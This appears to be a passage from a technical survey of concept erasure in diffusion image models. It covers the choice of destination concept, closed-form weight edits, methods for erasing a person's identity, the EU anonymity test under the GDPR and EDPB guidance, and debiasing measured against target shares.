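UCE leaves the choice of destination to the developer. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* tested seven destinations for one concept from each of five families, such as dogs and vehicles. Synonyms disturbed other concepts the least but also erased the target least effectively. Unrelated concepts and the empty prompt did about equal damage. The best compromise was a closely related concept that was not a synonym, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck". The two-dimensional example suggests that a nearby destination moves neighbours less because it needs a shorter shift.

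The same researchers automated the choice of destination with a method called AGE. It looks for a concept that differs from the target but that the edit is likely to disturb, since the concepts an edit disturbs most tend to be closely related to the target. The destination can be a blend of several words. In the researchers' test of erasing five kinds of object at once, five other kinds remained recognisable in 73.6% of pictures with AGE and 23.4% with UCE, compared with 78.0% for the original model. UCE erased the targets slightly more completely. AGE also fine-tunes the model, so its advantage does not come from the destination alone.

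In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the erasure method fixed and varied only the destination. Across ten concepts, destinations that overlapped with the target left too much of it visible, while distant ones suppressed it well but did the most damage to the rest of the model's output. They recommend a "sibling exclusive" concept, which belongs to the same category as the target but lacks its defining features. Siblings scored best on average, but the researchers designed the score themselves, and it gives no credit for suppression beyond a set threshold. Such a score may suit erasing an artist's style better than preventing abuse, where the few pictures that still get through matter a great deal.

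This advice also causes trouble for anonymity. The natural sibling of a real person is another real person, and a model that produced another woman's face when given one woman's name would move the harm to someone else. The usual destinations are more generic, such as those in *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), which uses "person" for celebrities, "dressed person" for nudity and "a painting in the style of an artist" for styles. But the edited name then takes on whatever the model associates with the generic words. According to *OPSD-Erase* (2026), which describes a newer training-based method, a poor choice can teach the model an unnatural or biased replacement.

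### What later formulas changed

Several later methods keep UCE's plan but protect preserved concepts more strictly. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows only changes $\Delta$ to the matrix that have no effect on the preserved embeddings, so $\Delta c_j=0$ for every preserved concept. The directions that remain available are called the null space. In the two-dimensional example, this rule gives the first matrix again, which keeps the preserved concept exactly in place but still moves the unlisted neighbour by 35% of the target's shift.

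Every independent concept on the preserved list uses up one direction, so a long list leaves few for erasing anything. SPEED therefore drops the concepts that the erasure would barely affect and adds variations of those that remain. It can erase 100 concepts in five seconds, but Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* that this excludes the time needed to prepare the preserved list.

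Sun and colleagues rotate the matrix instead of adding a correction to it. Halving the weights barely changed pictures of a cat, but a small rotation of the whole layer changed what the word "cat" produced. Rotating each part of the layer separately damaged image quality, so their method rotates all the parts together, which keeps the angles between them. When they erased 100 celebrities at once, a face detector still recognised 3.4% of the erased people, compared with 5.2% for SPEED and 58.7% for UCE.

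That gain may not carry over to debiasing. The method pushes the targets away from unwanted directions without requiring each one to reach an exact point, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures may end up somewhere in between. That is tolerable when the aim is to stop showing a celebrity, but a developer trying to shift "doctor" by just the right amount needs more precision. The change that improved erasing may therefore have made the formula less useful for the other aims.

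Larger models created a different problem. The key and value matrices contain about 19 million numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in SDXL. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty Space*, argue that UCE spreads tiny changes across all of them, which weakens the erasure. Their method, SPACE, adds a penalty on the size of every entry:

$$\min_W\;\mathcal{L}(W)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}|$$

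Here $\mathcal{L}$ is UCE's objective with the general pull included, $w_{ij}$ are the entries of the matrix, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty drives most entries to zero and concentrates the edit in the rest. The new objective has no one-step solution, so SPACE repeats a simple update up to 1,000 times, which takes less than two minutes.

On SDXL, SPACE cut the number of test pictures containing nudity from 61 to 16, while UCE cut it to 37. After SPACE edited the model to erase Van Gogh's style, a classifier still recognised it in 72% of pictures, compared with 86% after UCE. But SPACE also affected Picasso's style, which the edit was not meant to change, much more than UCE did. Recognition of Picasso fell from 100% to 58% with SPACE and to 98% with UCE.

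### What the formulas assume about prompts

All these formulas start from a text embedding of the target and assume that users' prompts will produce a similar one. Even the same word does not always do so, because the text encoder adds information about each word's position and mixes in information from the surrounding words. For example, "church" at the start of a prompt has a different embedding from "church" at the end. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues say this is why their method, which in theory preserves the listed concepts exactly, still reduced recognition of other objects by an average of 2.4 percentage points on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

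On FLUX, which has no separate cross-attention layers, they edited the layers that first embed the words, before the model adds information about position and context. The loss fell to 0.6 points, though the change of model may explain part of the improvement. The experiment shows that this kind of formula can work outside cross-attention if the developer can find a suitable linear layer.

A list of concepts may also miss biases that appear when words are combined. Gandikota and colleagues found that 50 of 100 pictures of a "person" showed a man, compared with 88 for a "successful person". An edit that balances "chief executive" could therefore leave "successful chief executive" mostly male.

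Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, object to relying on hand-written lists. Their method, PARSE, compares how each token in the text encoder's vocabulary steers the denoising with how the target does. It erases the tokens that consistently produce pictures containing the target and protects the rest. It then searches for artificial words that still bring the target back, and erases those too unless doing so conflicts with the protected concepts. The list therefore depends much less on what the developer thinks to include, but the erasure still covers only the triggers that the search finds.

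An implicit prompt describes a concept without naming it, so it may not use the embedding that the developer edited. For nudity, the developer can add more words to the list. A person is harder to cover because a user could describe her by her job, her appearance or a well-known photograph, and many of those words also describe other people the model should still be able to draw.

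## Anonymity: when a model no longer identifies a person

Suppose the company edits its model, types in the woman's name, gets a picture of a stranger and tells her that the model has forgotten her. This could mean that her photographs no longer influence the model's weights, that nobody can extract them from the model, or that the model can no longer draw her likeness. The picture is evidence only for the last claim, and it is weak evidence because prompts that don't use her name might still produce her likeness.

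### Influence, extraction and likeness

In *Gradient Surgery for One-shot Unlearning on Generative Model*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid retraining small image generators by approximating its effect with a single round of updates. They could not test the method on one person's data, because they knew of no way to tell a generator trained with a particular photograph from one trained without it, so they deleted large groups instead. After they removed the men from a generator of celebrity faces, the share of men in its pictures fell from 39% to 15%. A company that promises a woman that her photographs no longer influence its model has the same problem of proof, because it has no group whose share of the pictures it can measure.

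Preventing extraction does not stop a model from generating a person's likeness, because a model that never reproduces any of their photographs might still draw their face in a new pose.

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Unlearning for Any Identity*, point out that a face generator can easily reconstruct the face of someone who was not in its training data from a photograph that a user supplies. Similarly, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Damnatio Memoriae*, explain that deleting someone's images and retraining a face recognition model does not stop it from recognising them, because it has learned to compare faces in general.

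### The European test for an anonymous model

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, does not apply to anonymous information, so companies have a strong reason to call a trained model anonymous. In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national regulators agree on common positions, when companies may do so. The EDPB answered that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators must examine each case.

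Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data was used to train it: that someone extracts personal data about them directly from the model, and that someone obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else. Which means are reasonably likely depends on the training data and the model, who can get access to it, what else those people know, how much time and money they would need, and what technology is available or in development.

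Erasing one person's name does little to meet this test, which covers everyone in the training data. The test also considers direct access to the weights, and regulators may expect a public model to withstand more attacks than one that only employees can use. The EDPB mentions measures that make it harder to obtain personal data through queries but may not reduce the risk of direct extraction. Most erasure methods probably belong in that group, because researchers have often recovered erased concepts. Passing an evaluation against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. Even a distorted portrait may count against the model, because the EDPB includes inaccurate data inferred from it.

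In other ways, the test may protect the woman less than she wants. A model can pass even if her photographs influenced its weights. The test also covers only people in the training data. If the company never had her photographs and a user uploads one, the model itself could still count as anonymous, although the GDPR would apply to what the company does with the upload.

Later law has focused on who holds the data. In EDPS v SRB (September 2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the same dataset can be personal data in one organisation's hands and anonymous in another's (Joshi, Brookes and Young, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*, 2026). *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's regulator, the IDPC, confirms that the EDPB took this ruling into account in the draft guidelines it adopted in July 2026.

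The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treat a person as identifiable if someone can distinguish her from others in a given context and treat her differently as a result, even without knowing her name. The guidelines also discuss a case about a press release. Because its readers included investigative journalists, the court had to consider what those journalists could find out, not just what an average reader could. By the same reasoning, a company that publishes a model's weights would have to consider what the most skilled people likely to download them could find out.

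A second set of draft guidelines, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), notes that companies often scrape data without the knowledge of the people concerned. Many of these people will therefore never know that they have a request to make. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the guidelines' acknowledgement that it is currently hard to make a model unlearn what it has learned.

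### How researchers score a likeness

To check whether a picture still shows a particular person, researchers usually pass it through a face recognition network. The network turns each face into an embedding and is trained to give photographs of the same person similar embeddings. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 for identical embeddings and usually close to 0 for unrelated people. In four example pairs from Öztürk and colleagues, each showing the same person on separate occasions, the scores were between 0.62 and 0.74.

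A recognition system reports a match when the score passes a threshold. Its operators set that threshold according to how many false matches they will accept. Öztürk and colleagues report results at false-match rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, but the papers on generating faces mostly report average scores. An average can be low even if some pictures pass the threshold, and a few recognisable pictures may be enough for someone to harm the person they show.

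Scores from different papers are hard to compare because researchers calculate them differently. Some compare the pictures a model makes from the same input before and after the edit, while others compare new pictures with the average embedding of the person's real photographs. For celebrities, a simpler measure is whether a classifier trained on famous faces still gives the right name.

### Erasing people by name

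MACE (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a method for erasing many concepts at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and it identifies the people to erase by their names. The researchers wanted to balance generality with specificity. An erased concept should stay absent however the user phrases the prompt (generality), while other concepts should remain, including people who share part of an erased name (specificity).

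The words around a name carry some of its meaning, because the text encoder mixes information between neighbouring words. Lu, Wang and colleagues showed this by replacing the embedding of "puppy" in a prompt with that of the end-of-prompt marker, after which the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore begins with a closed-form edit, similar to UCE's, that changes the keys and values of the surrounding words but not those of the name. In "a photo of Bill Clinton", for example, the word "photo" would get the key and value it has in "a photo of a person".

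MACE then deals with the name itself. The original model draws eight pictures of the person, and a segmentation program marks where the person appears in each. For each person, MACE trains a small add-on to the key and value matrices, known as a LoRA module, to minimise

$$\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{l}\lVert A^{i}_{t,l}\odot M\rVert_F^2$$

Here $S$ contains the tokens of the name, and $A^{i}_{t,l}$ is a map of how strongly each region of the picture responds to token $i$ in layer $l$ at denoising step $t$. The mask $M$ keeps only the regions where the person appears, and the norm sums the squares of the remaining values. Training therefore weakens the link between the name and the regions where the face would form. A final closed-form step merges the add-ons for all the people into one set of weights.

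MACE protects other people with the same first name by concentrating its training on late denoising steps, from 400 to 200 in a 1,000-step countdown. Early in denoising, the picture is a vague outline that could become anyone, and the identity appears only later. The early steps, which images of Bill Clinton and Bill Murray share, therefore stay mostly unchanged.

Lu, Wang and colleagues tested this on 200 celebrities, erasing 100 and trying to keep the other 100. They combined the two results in a harmonic mean,

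$$H_c=\frac{2}{(1-\text{Acc}_e)^{-1}+(\text{Acc}_s)^{-1}}$$

where $\text{Acc}_e$ is the share of pictures in which a celebrity classifier still recognised an erased person, and $\text{Acc}_s$ is the share in which it recognised a retained one. The harmonic mean is high only if the method does well on both.

| Version of MACE | Erased people recognised (%) | Retained people recognised (%) | $H_c$ (%) |
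|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to surrounding words only | 67.8 | 85.1 | 46.7 |
| Add-ons combined by simple weighting, no focus on later steps | 0.1 | 32.2 | 48.7 |
| Add-ons merged by formula, no focus on later steps | 18.7 | 61.8 | 70.2 |
| Full method | 4.3 | 84.6 | 89.8 |

The original model drew all 200 celebrities recognisably more than 99% of the time. With the full method, the classifier failed to recognise a retained celebrity in about one picture in seven, so erasing some people also made the model worse at drawing others. Some other methods had a different side effect. After ESD erased the 100 celebrities, their names often produced pictures without a human face.

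The evidence for generality comes mainly from objects. Across ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the erased object in 8.5% of pictures when the prompt named it and in 10.5% when the prompt used a synonym. Lu, Wang and colleagues chose objects because their synonyms are more precise than those for celebrities. That is a reasonable experimental design, but it doesn't show whether a nickname or a description still brings back the woman's face, which would matter most to her.

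### Redirecting a face

GUIDE, a method by Seo and colleagues, does not rely on names. It edits a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of generator that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a face. A separate encoder can find the code that reproduces a given photograph, and users can then alter the face with editing tools. GUIDE aims to make the generator produce someone else's face from the code of the person being erased.

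An obvious destination is the generator's average face. But if her own face is already close to average, the result may still look like her. GUIDE therefore goes past the average and out the other side:

$$w_t=\bar w-d\,\frac{w_u-\bar w}{\lVert w_u-\bar w\rVert}$$

Here $w_u$ is her code, $\bar w$ is the average code and $w_t$ is the destination. The difference $w_u-\bar w$ represents how her face differs from the average, and GUIDE reverses it. Seo and colleagues set the distance $d$ to 30 because much larger values produced corrupted faces.

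Training then changes the generator so that her code produces the face that the destination code produced in the original. It does the same for slightly altered versions of her code, so that the edit covers more than one photograph of her. It also penalises changes to faces generated from randomly chosen codes, to limit the effect on other people.

Seo and colleagues trained GUIDE on one photograph per person and tested it on other photographs of the same person. The photographs came from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity pictures that the generator had not seen in training. The similarity between reconstructions before and after the edit was 0.03 for the photograph used to train GUIDE and 0.17 for the others. A simple redirection to the average face scored 0.12 and 0.28. GUIDE also changed the overall distribution of pictures less, with an FID of 7.88 from the original generator, compared with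 9.52 for the redirection. Erasing a person took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

The gap between 0.03 and 0.17 matters because a company will never have every photograph of her. *LEGATO* (2026), a later method for the same setting, also learns from one picture and is tested on others.

### A substitute for each person

GUIDE erases one person at a time. In *SUGAR*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) set out to erase many people, either together or as requests arrive. They also objected on privacy grounds to replacing an erased person's face with an average one. An attacker who puts in someone's photograph and gets back the average face can infer that the person has been erased from the model.

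SUGAR keeps GUIDE's formula but replaces the fixed direction with a learned one:

$$w_t=\bar w-d\,\frac{T(w_u-\bar w)}{\lVert T(w_u-\bar w)\rVert}$$

The function $T$ is a small network trained to produce a substitute whose finished picture looks like a different person. The training also rewards internal features close to the original's, so that the substitute remains a plausible face. SUGAR then trains the generator to produce that substitute from her code and from nearby codes.

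Nguyen and colleagues found that the people most at risk from an edit were those whose codes were close to the erased person's. To protect them, SUGAR estimates how important each weight $\theta_i$ is for faces around hers and makes important weights more costly to change:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ewc}}=\frac12\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the weight before the edit and $F_i$ is its estimated importance. This is cheaper than checking every neighbour's face during training.

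The table shows similarity scores before and after the edit. A good edit results in low scores for forgotten people and high scores for retained people. The retained people come from FFHQ, the face dataset used to train the generator.

| People erased | Forgotten, GUIDE | Forgotten, SUGAR | Retained, GUIDE | Retained, SUGAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
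| 20 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 50 | −0.04 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

GUIDE seems to forget people more thoroughly than SUGAR, but once it has been made to forget 50 people, it has also forgotten nearly everyone else. SUGAR preserves more, though its scores for forgotten and retained people are not far apart at that point. GUIDE's score for forgetting one person is also well above the scores Seo and colleagues reported, which shows how much these numbers depend on the set-up.

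Nguyen and colleagues say that no clear similarity score marks the point at which people see a different person, so they asked 60 participants to match faces among five options. For forgotten people, 80–100% of participants failed with both SUGAR and GUIDE, compared with 80% expected from random guessing. For retained people, participants chose correctly 86% of the time with SUGAR and 1.9% with GUIDE. This is better evidence for SUGAR than the similarity scores are. It is still a lenient test of anonymity, because a colleague or former partner would know the person's face far better than a survey participant would.

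### Editing a model that takes face embeddings

Some diffusion models take a face embedding instead of a name. Arc2Face, which builds on Stable Diffusion 1.5, inserts an embedding from a recognition network into a fixed prompt for a photo of a person. There is no name to block. Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, therefore reassign the target's embedding to a stand-in, which they call an anchor. When the edited model receives the embedding $c_f$ of the person to forget, its noise estimate should match

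$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(c_a)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon(c_f)-\epsilon(c_a)\big]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the original model's estimate and $c_a$ is the anchor's embedding. With $\eta=0$, the model simply imitates the anchor. A positive $\eta$ pushes it further away from the original person. That push turned out to be necessary, because at $\eta=0$ the pictures still scored 0.56 for similarity to the person who was meant to disappear. A second term in the training, with ten times the weight, keeps the estimates for other people close to the original model's.

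An anchor that is too similar to the target leaves her recognisable, while one that is too different can damage the pictures. The researchers found the best balance at a similarity of about 0.2. They trained only the cross-attention layers that best distinguished identities, about 4% of the model's weights. They also used random blends of the target's embeddings in training, so that the edit would cover her face more broadly than a few photographs.

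The researchers erased 50 people who appear in CelebA-HQ, using a fresh copy of the model for each person. The scores below compare generated pictures with the average embedding of the relevant person's photographs. SISS is a method for removing particular training pictures, and WID is an earlier identity-erasure method that has no term to protect other people.

| Model | Similarity to the forgotten person | Retained people's similarity to themselves |
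|---|---|---|
| Original Arc2Face | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| SISS | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| UCE | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| WID | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| PIU | 0.31 | 0.72 |

PIU and WID hide the target about equally well, but only PIU leaves other people nearly unchanged. A score of 0.31 is less worrying than it looks because the researchers deliberately chose anchors who already scored about 0.2. The main score uses the same recognition network that supplies Arc2Face's inputs, so PIU might do less well against another network. The researchers therefore ran additional tests with a second one.

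### Look-alikes, shared names and borrowed faces

All of these methods assume that someone has already decided which person the model should forget. That decision can be difficult when the person has an identical twin. GUIDE, SUGAR and PIU extend the edit to the area around a person's face in the model's internal representations, so that it also works on new photographs of her. Her twin's photographs are likely to fall in the same area. If the company instead keeps the model able to generate the twin, a user can upload the twin's photograph and pass off the result as her.

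Erasing a person by name would spare a look-alike with a different name, but a user could still present a picture of the look-alike as the erased person. European law may be more flexible than the technology. The EDPB says that information can relate to a person through its purpose or effect as well as its content, so such a picture could arguably relate to the erased person.

Erasing one person's name can remove the likeness of someone else who shares it. MACE can keep Bill Murray while erasing Bill Clinton because their surnames differ, but two people called Paul Walker have the same prompt. If a private individual called Paul Walker asks a company to erase his name, the edit removes the actor's likeness and probably does nothing for him, because the model never drew him. The company could ask for a photograph to establish which Paul Walker is asking, but the name would still be ambiguous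 to the model.

A model's only source for a private person's likeness may be a photograph that a user uploads, sometimes to make a sexual deepfake. Erasing her name does not help in that case, so the edit has to change how the model processes faces. *IREU* (2026) edits only the encoder that processes the photograph in a portrait generator. The edit also worked on photographs of the erased person that were not used in training, while an earlier method, BIA, still produced pictures of her that looked rather like the original. Such an edit could protect her on the service of a company that uses it, but not from a user who has the original encoder or uploads her photograph to another company's model.

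PIU risks moving the harm to another real person, because its anchor is the average embedding of someone else's photographs. The positive $\eta$ takes the result beyond a simple copy of the anchor, but Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues still judge success partly by whether the pictures take on the anchor's facial characteristics. Without the term that protects other people, pictures of people unconnected to the request also drifted towards the anchor. The same drift occurred with WID.

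An invented substitute is safer but could still resemble a third person, because SUGAR's training objective compares the new face only with the person it replaces. A company could compare each substitute with a large gallery of real faces, but it would have to hold that gallery. It could also use one generic face for everyone, but that would bring back the tell-tale sign that Nguyen and colleagues wanted to avoid.

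### Needing pictures of someone in order to forget them

An edit that erases a person's face usually needs pictures of that face, as an output filter does, and so does any check that the face is gone. Researchers have partly avoided collecting new photographs by using pictures that the model generates, but this works only if the model already draws the person well. MACE needs eight generated pictures per person. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 64 and pairs each with an edited version in which the prompt says "a man" or "a woman" instead of the name.

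For someone whose name the model has not learned, the company can try to collect as little data as possible. GUIDE needs one photograph. PIU starts training from random noise and does not need to process the original pictures at that stage, but it does need their embeddings. Recognition systems use embeddings to identify faces, so replacing a photograph with its embedding does not make the record anonymous.

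Collecting too few images of a person can also weaken their anonymity. Öztürk and colleagues edited recognition models using only some of each person's images. Their most effective method prevented a match whenever at least one of the two photographs being compared had been used in the editing. It is harder to prevent a match between two new photographs of the same person, which are what a stranger with a camera would have.

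The company could delete her pictures once the edit is finished. That would respect her request more fully, but it would make it harder to check later whether an update had made the model able to depict her again. The EDPB expects companies to document their tests and reassess the risks regularly, so keeping proof of erasure conflicts with deleting everything.

The same difficulty helps explain why the tests use so many celebrities. Lu, Wang and colleagues chose their 200 because the model already drew them recognisably. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) erases ten celebrities at once, and the examples in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning* are Angelina Jolie and Brad Pitt. The choice is reasonable, because nobody can measure whether a face has disappeared if the model never drew it. But a celebrity has a distinctive name strongly linked to one face, while a private person may have a common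 name, few photographs and no link between the two. Success with celebrities is therefore weak evidence that erasure would work for a private person.

GUIDE and SUGAR provide somewhat better evidence about private people, because they work from a face and do not depend on fame. Seo and colleagues also tested GUIDE on invented faces, which were harder to erase than those of celebrities, with a score of 0.14 against 0.03. Faces close to the average were the hardest, so a person with an ordinary face may be harder to erase than the usual test subjects.

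### Thousands of requests

Real requests would arrive one after another, and each edit would start from a model changed by earlier edits. The computing time is manageable, since 10,000 requests at 20 minutes each would occupy one graphics processor for about 139 days. The accumulating damage to the model's images of other people is a larger problem. MACE's combined score fell noticeably as the number of erased celebrities rose from 10 to 100, and Lu, Wang and colleagues warn that this decline could limit the erasure of thousands.

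SUGAR is the main attempt to handle successive removal requests. Nguyen and colleagues tested it over four rounds of requests and found that retained faces kept their appearance, while GUIDE degraded them a little more each round. They also report removing up to 200 people. That is a useful advance, but their results at 50 removals already show a substantial loss of likeness for people who should have stayed the same. PIU has so far removed only one person per model. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues suggest that its small, localised edits would suit successive requests, but this has not been tested.

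A company could collect requests and process them together, as MACE does with its add-ons. This avoids training each edit on top of the last, but it makes people wait, and the company must redo the batch or make another edit when the next person asks. It could instead delete the photographs as requests come in and leave them out of the next model it trains, though that model may still draw some of those people.

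Even if a company could handle unlimited removal requests, it would help only the people who make them. The European test also covers people in the training data who never ask, so a company that wants to call its model anonymous has to start protecting them before requests arrive. The EDPB tells regulators to look at whether the company avoided unnecessary personal data when choosing its sources, filtered out what it did not need, and used techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the trained model.

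## Bias mitigation: changing proportions instead of removing a concept

If a user asks for a hundred pictures of chief executives and nearly all show men, each picture is a reasonable answer to the prompt, and the bias is visible only in the whole set. Debiasing therefore differs from erasing a person's likeness, where a single recognisable picture can count as a failure.

A stereotype is a skewed association between two concepts that are both legitimate, so deleting either one would not help. What has to change is how often the model combines the two when the prompt leaves the choice open. If the desired share of women is $q$, the edited model should satisfy

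$$P(\text{woman}\mid\text{“chief executive”})=q,\qquad P(\text{woman}\mid\text{“a woman chief executive”})\approx1$$

Full erasure has a different definition. Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, require the pictures $X$ to be statistically independent of whether the prompt contains the concept ($C=1$) or not ($C=0$):

$$P(X\mid C=1)=P(X\mid C=0)$$

If the concept "woman" were erased, adding that word to a prompt would have no effect, and the user could not specify a woman chief executive.

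### An older meaning of concept erasure

In research on language models, "concept erasure" often means something that sounds closer to debiasing. The aim is to make a protected attribute, such as gender, undetectable in the model's internal representations, so that a classifier working from them cannot use it.

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact version of this for linear predictors, which multiply the numbers in an embedding by fixed weights and add them up. An embedding is "linearly guarded" if no linear predictor can guess the attribute better than a constant guess would, under any convex loss (a broad family of error measures that includes the usual ones for training classifiers). The paper proves that this happens exactly when every group has the same average embedding:

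$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=i]=\mathbb{E}[X]\quad\text{for every group } i$$

Here $X$ is the embedding and $Z$ is the group label. Equal averages are enough because a linear predictor's average output for a group depends only on the group's average embedding. With a convex loss, the predictor's average loss on a group cannot be lower than the loss at that average output. If the average embeddings are equal, the average output is the same for every group, so predicting that output for everyone does at least as well.

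LEACE then finds the smallest change that makes the averages equal:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the group labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, this removes at most one direction. The paper also applies the edit to every layer of a language model in turn.

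Equal averages can still leave plenty of information behind. Suppose the edit leaves one number, which is always 0 for women, and for men is −1 two times in three and 2 otherwise. Both groups average 0, so the embedding is linearly guarded, but checking whether the number is 0 separates the groups perfectly. Even ranking people by the number reveals something, because a randomly chosen woman ranks above a randomly chosen man two times in three. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about rankings, which the guarantee does not cover.

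An image generator is far from linear, so it could use whatever gender information remains. The larger problem is that the guarantee covers only what can be read from an embedding, so it does not control the share of women in the images. Even when a prompt contains no trace of gender, the generator still has to depict a person, and that person's gender may depend on the model's learned associations with suits and boardrooms.

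Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, ran into a related difficulty when they applied this kind of projection to image prompts. They collected prompts that mention a group, such as "a lady playing computer", and used a technique called Fair PCA to find a projection that suppresses the differences between groups. (*LEACE* proves that Fair PCA can also achieve linear guardedness with suitable settings.) The projection alone could make people look overly neutral, for example by producing a man with feminine features. The researchers therefore added some of the group difference back:

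$$\bar E''=\bar E'+\epsilon\,\delta\,\nu_g$$

Here, $\bar E'$ is the projected prompt embedding, $\nu_g$ is the direction that distinguishes group $g$, $\delta$ is an amount drawn at random from those observed in real prompts, and $\epsilon$ sets the overall strength. The method erases gender and then restores it in varying amounts, because a balanced set needs recognisable men and women. Fu and colleagues report that fairness improves significantly, while image quality and match with the prompt decline moderately.

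### Measuring the skew

Gandikota and colleagues measure bias as the distance between the desired and actual shares of a group, relative to the desired share:

$$\Delta=\frac{|p_{\text{desired}}-p_{\text{actual}}|}{p_{\text{desired}}}$$

Stable Diffusion generated women in only 6% of its pictures for "CEO". With a goal of 50%, the deviation score is $|0.50-0.06|/0.50=0.88$. A score of 0.22 corresponds to a gap of 11 percentage points, so women make up about 39% or 61% of the pictures. Because the score is the same in both cases, a method that turned a mostly male profession into a mostly female one could look like an improvement.

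Small samples also produce some deviation by chance. Gandikota and colleagues used 250 pictures for each profession. A perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.05 on average with that many pictures and about 0.15 with 30, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

### Adjusting each profession until it balances

UCE leaves the strength of each push towards an attribute to the developer, and using the same strength for every profession would overcorrect some and undercorrect others. Gandikota and colleagues' algorithm finds a separate strength for each one by repeating four steps:

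1. Generate trial pictures for every profession on the edit list, and use CLIP to count how often each attribute appears.
2. If all of a profession's shares are within 5 percentage points of the goal, move it to the list of preserved concepts.
3. For each remaining profession, set the weight on each attribute in proportion to its shortfall, and add the weighted attributes to the profession's destination value.
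4. Apply the editing formula to all the remaining professions at once.

For "CEO", the first round would add a push towards "female" proportional to 0.44 and an equal push away from "male". The published pseudocode subtracts the desired share from the current one, which would worsen the skew if the step size is positive, so the sign is probably a misprint. The algorithm moves finished professions to the preserved list to protect them while it edits the others, and it stops when the edit list is empty.

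The table compares UCE with its predecessor, TIME. It shows the deviation for five randomly picked professions and the average for all 35 tested.

| Profession | Original model | TIME | TIME with preserved concepts | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Teacher | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Sheriff | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Analyst | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
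| Doctor | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Average of 35 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

Much of UCE's improvement over TIME comes from protecting other concepts, and a smaller part comes from the rest of its procedure. After the edit, teachers and librarians are about as balanced as 250 pictures can show, but doctors and analysts are less balanced. The average imbalance of 0.22 is well above the 0.10 that the algorithm's stopping rule allows, perhaps because the trial samples were too small or because later edits shifted professions that had already passed. The researchers used CLIP both to tune the edit and to score it, so some of the measured balance could reflect CLIP's mistakes about who looks male or female.

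### Steering the pictures as they form

Several newer methods intervene during generation without changing the model's weights. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues, 2025) presents DeCoDi, which adds a term to classifier-free guidance that pushes each picture away from the overrepresented group. For nurses, the description of what to avoid includes "woman", "long hair", "makeup" and "nurturing demeanor". For each of three professions, two people labelled 200 pictures generated with DeCoDi and 200 generated without it.

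| What the raters counted | Original | After DeCoDi |
|---|---|---|
| Women among nurses | 99.5% | 13.0% |
| White people among firefighters | 88.5% | 11.25% |
| Elderly people among chief executives | 55.75% | 0.5% |

DeCoDi changed every stereotype it targeted, but it overshot each time. For nurses, the deviation from the 50% goal fell only from 0.99 to 0.74, and most of the nurses were now men. Young people went from 1.25% of chief executives to 87.5%, and Kupssinskü and colleagues acknowledge that this set is as biased as before, in a different direction. The method applies the same kind of change to every picture and has no target share at which it stops, so a technique that suits suppression works poorly for debiasing. DeCoDi also changed attributes it did not target, raising the share of elderly people among nurses from 2% to 33.5%, while 96.5% of the chief executives were still men.

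SelfDebias, from Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas (2025), in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, does aim for a distribution, and it does not need anyone to name the bias first. It generates 2,000 pictures from a general prompt and groups them by similarity, using CLIP's image embeddings. During later generation, a small network estimates which group each unfinished picture is heading for. The method then adjusts the model's internal activity to reduce

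$$\text{KL}(P\,\Vert\,U)=\sum_j P_j\log\frac{P_j}{U_j}$$

where $P_j$ is the current batch's average share in group $j$ and $U_j$ is the target share. The sum is zero when the shares match. The target is roughly even, with less weight for finer subdivisions.

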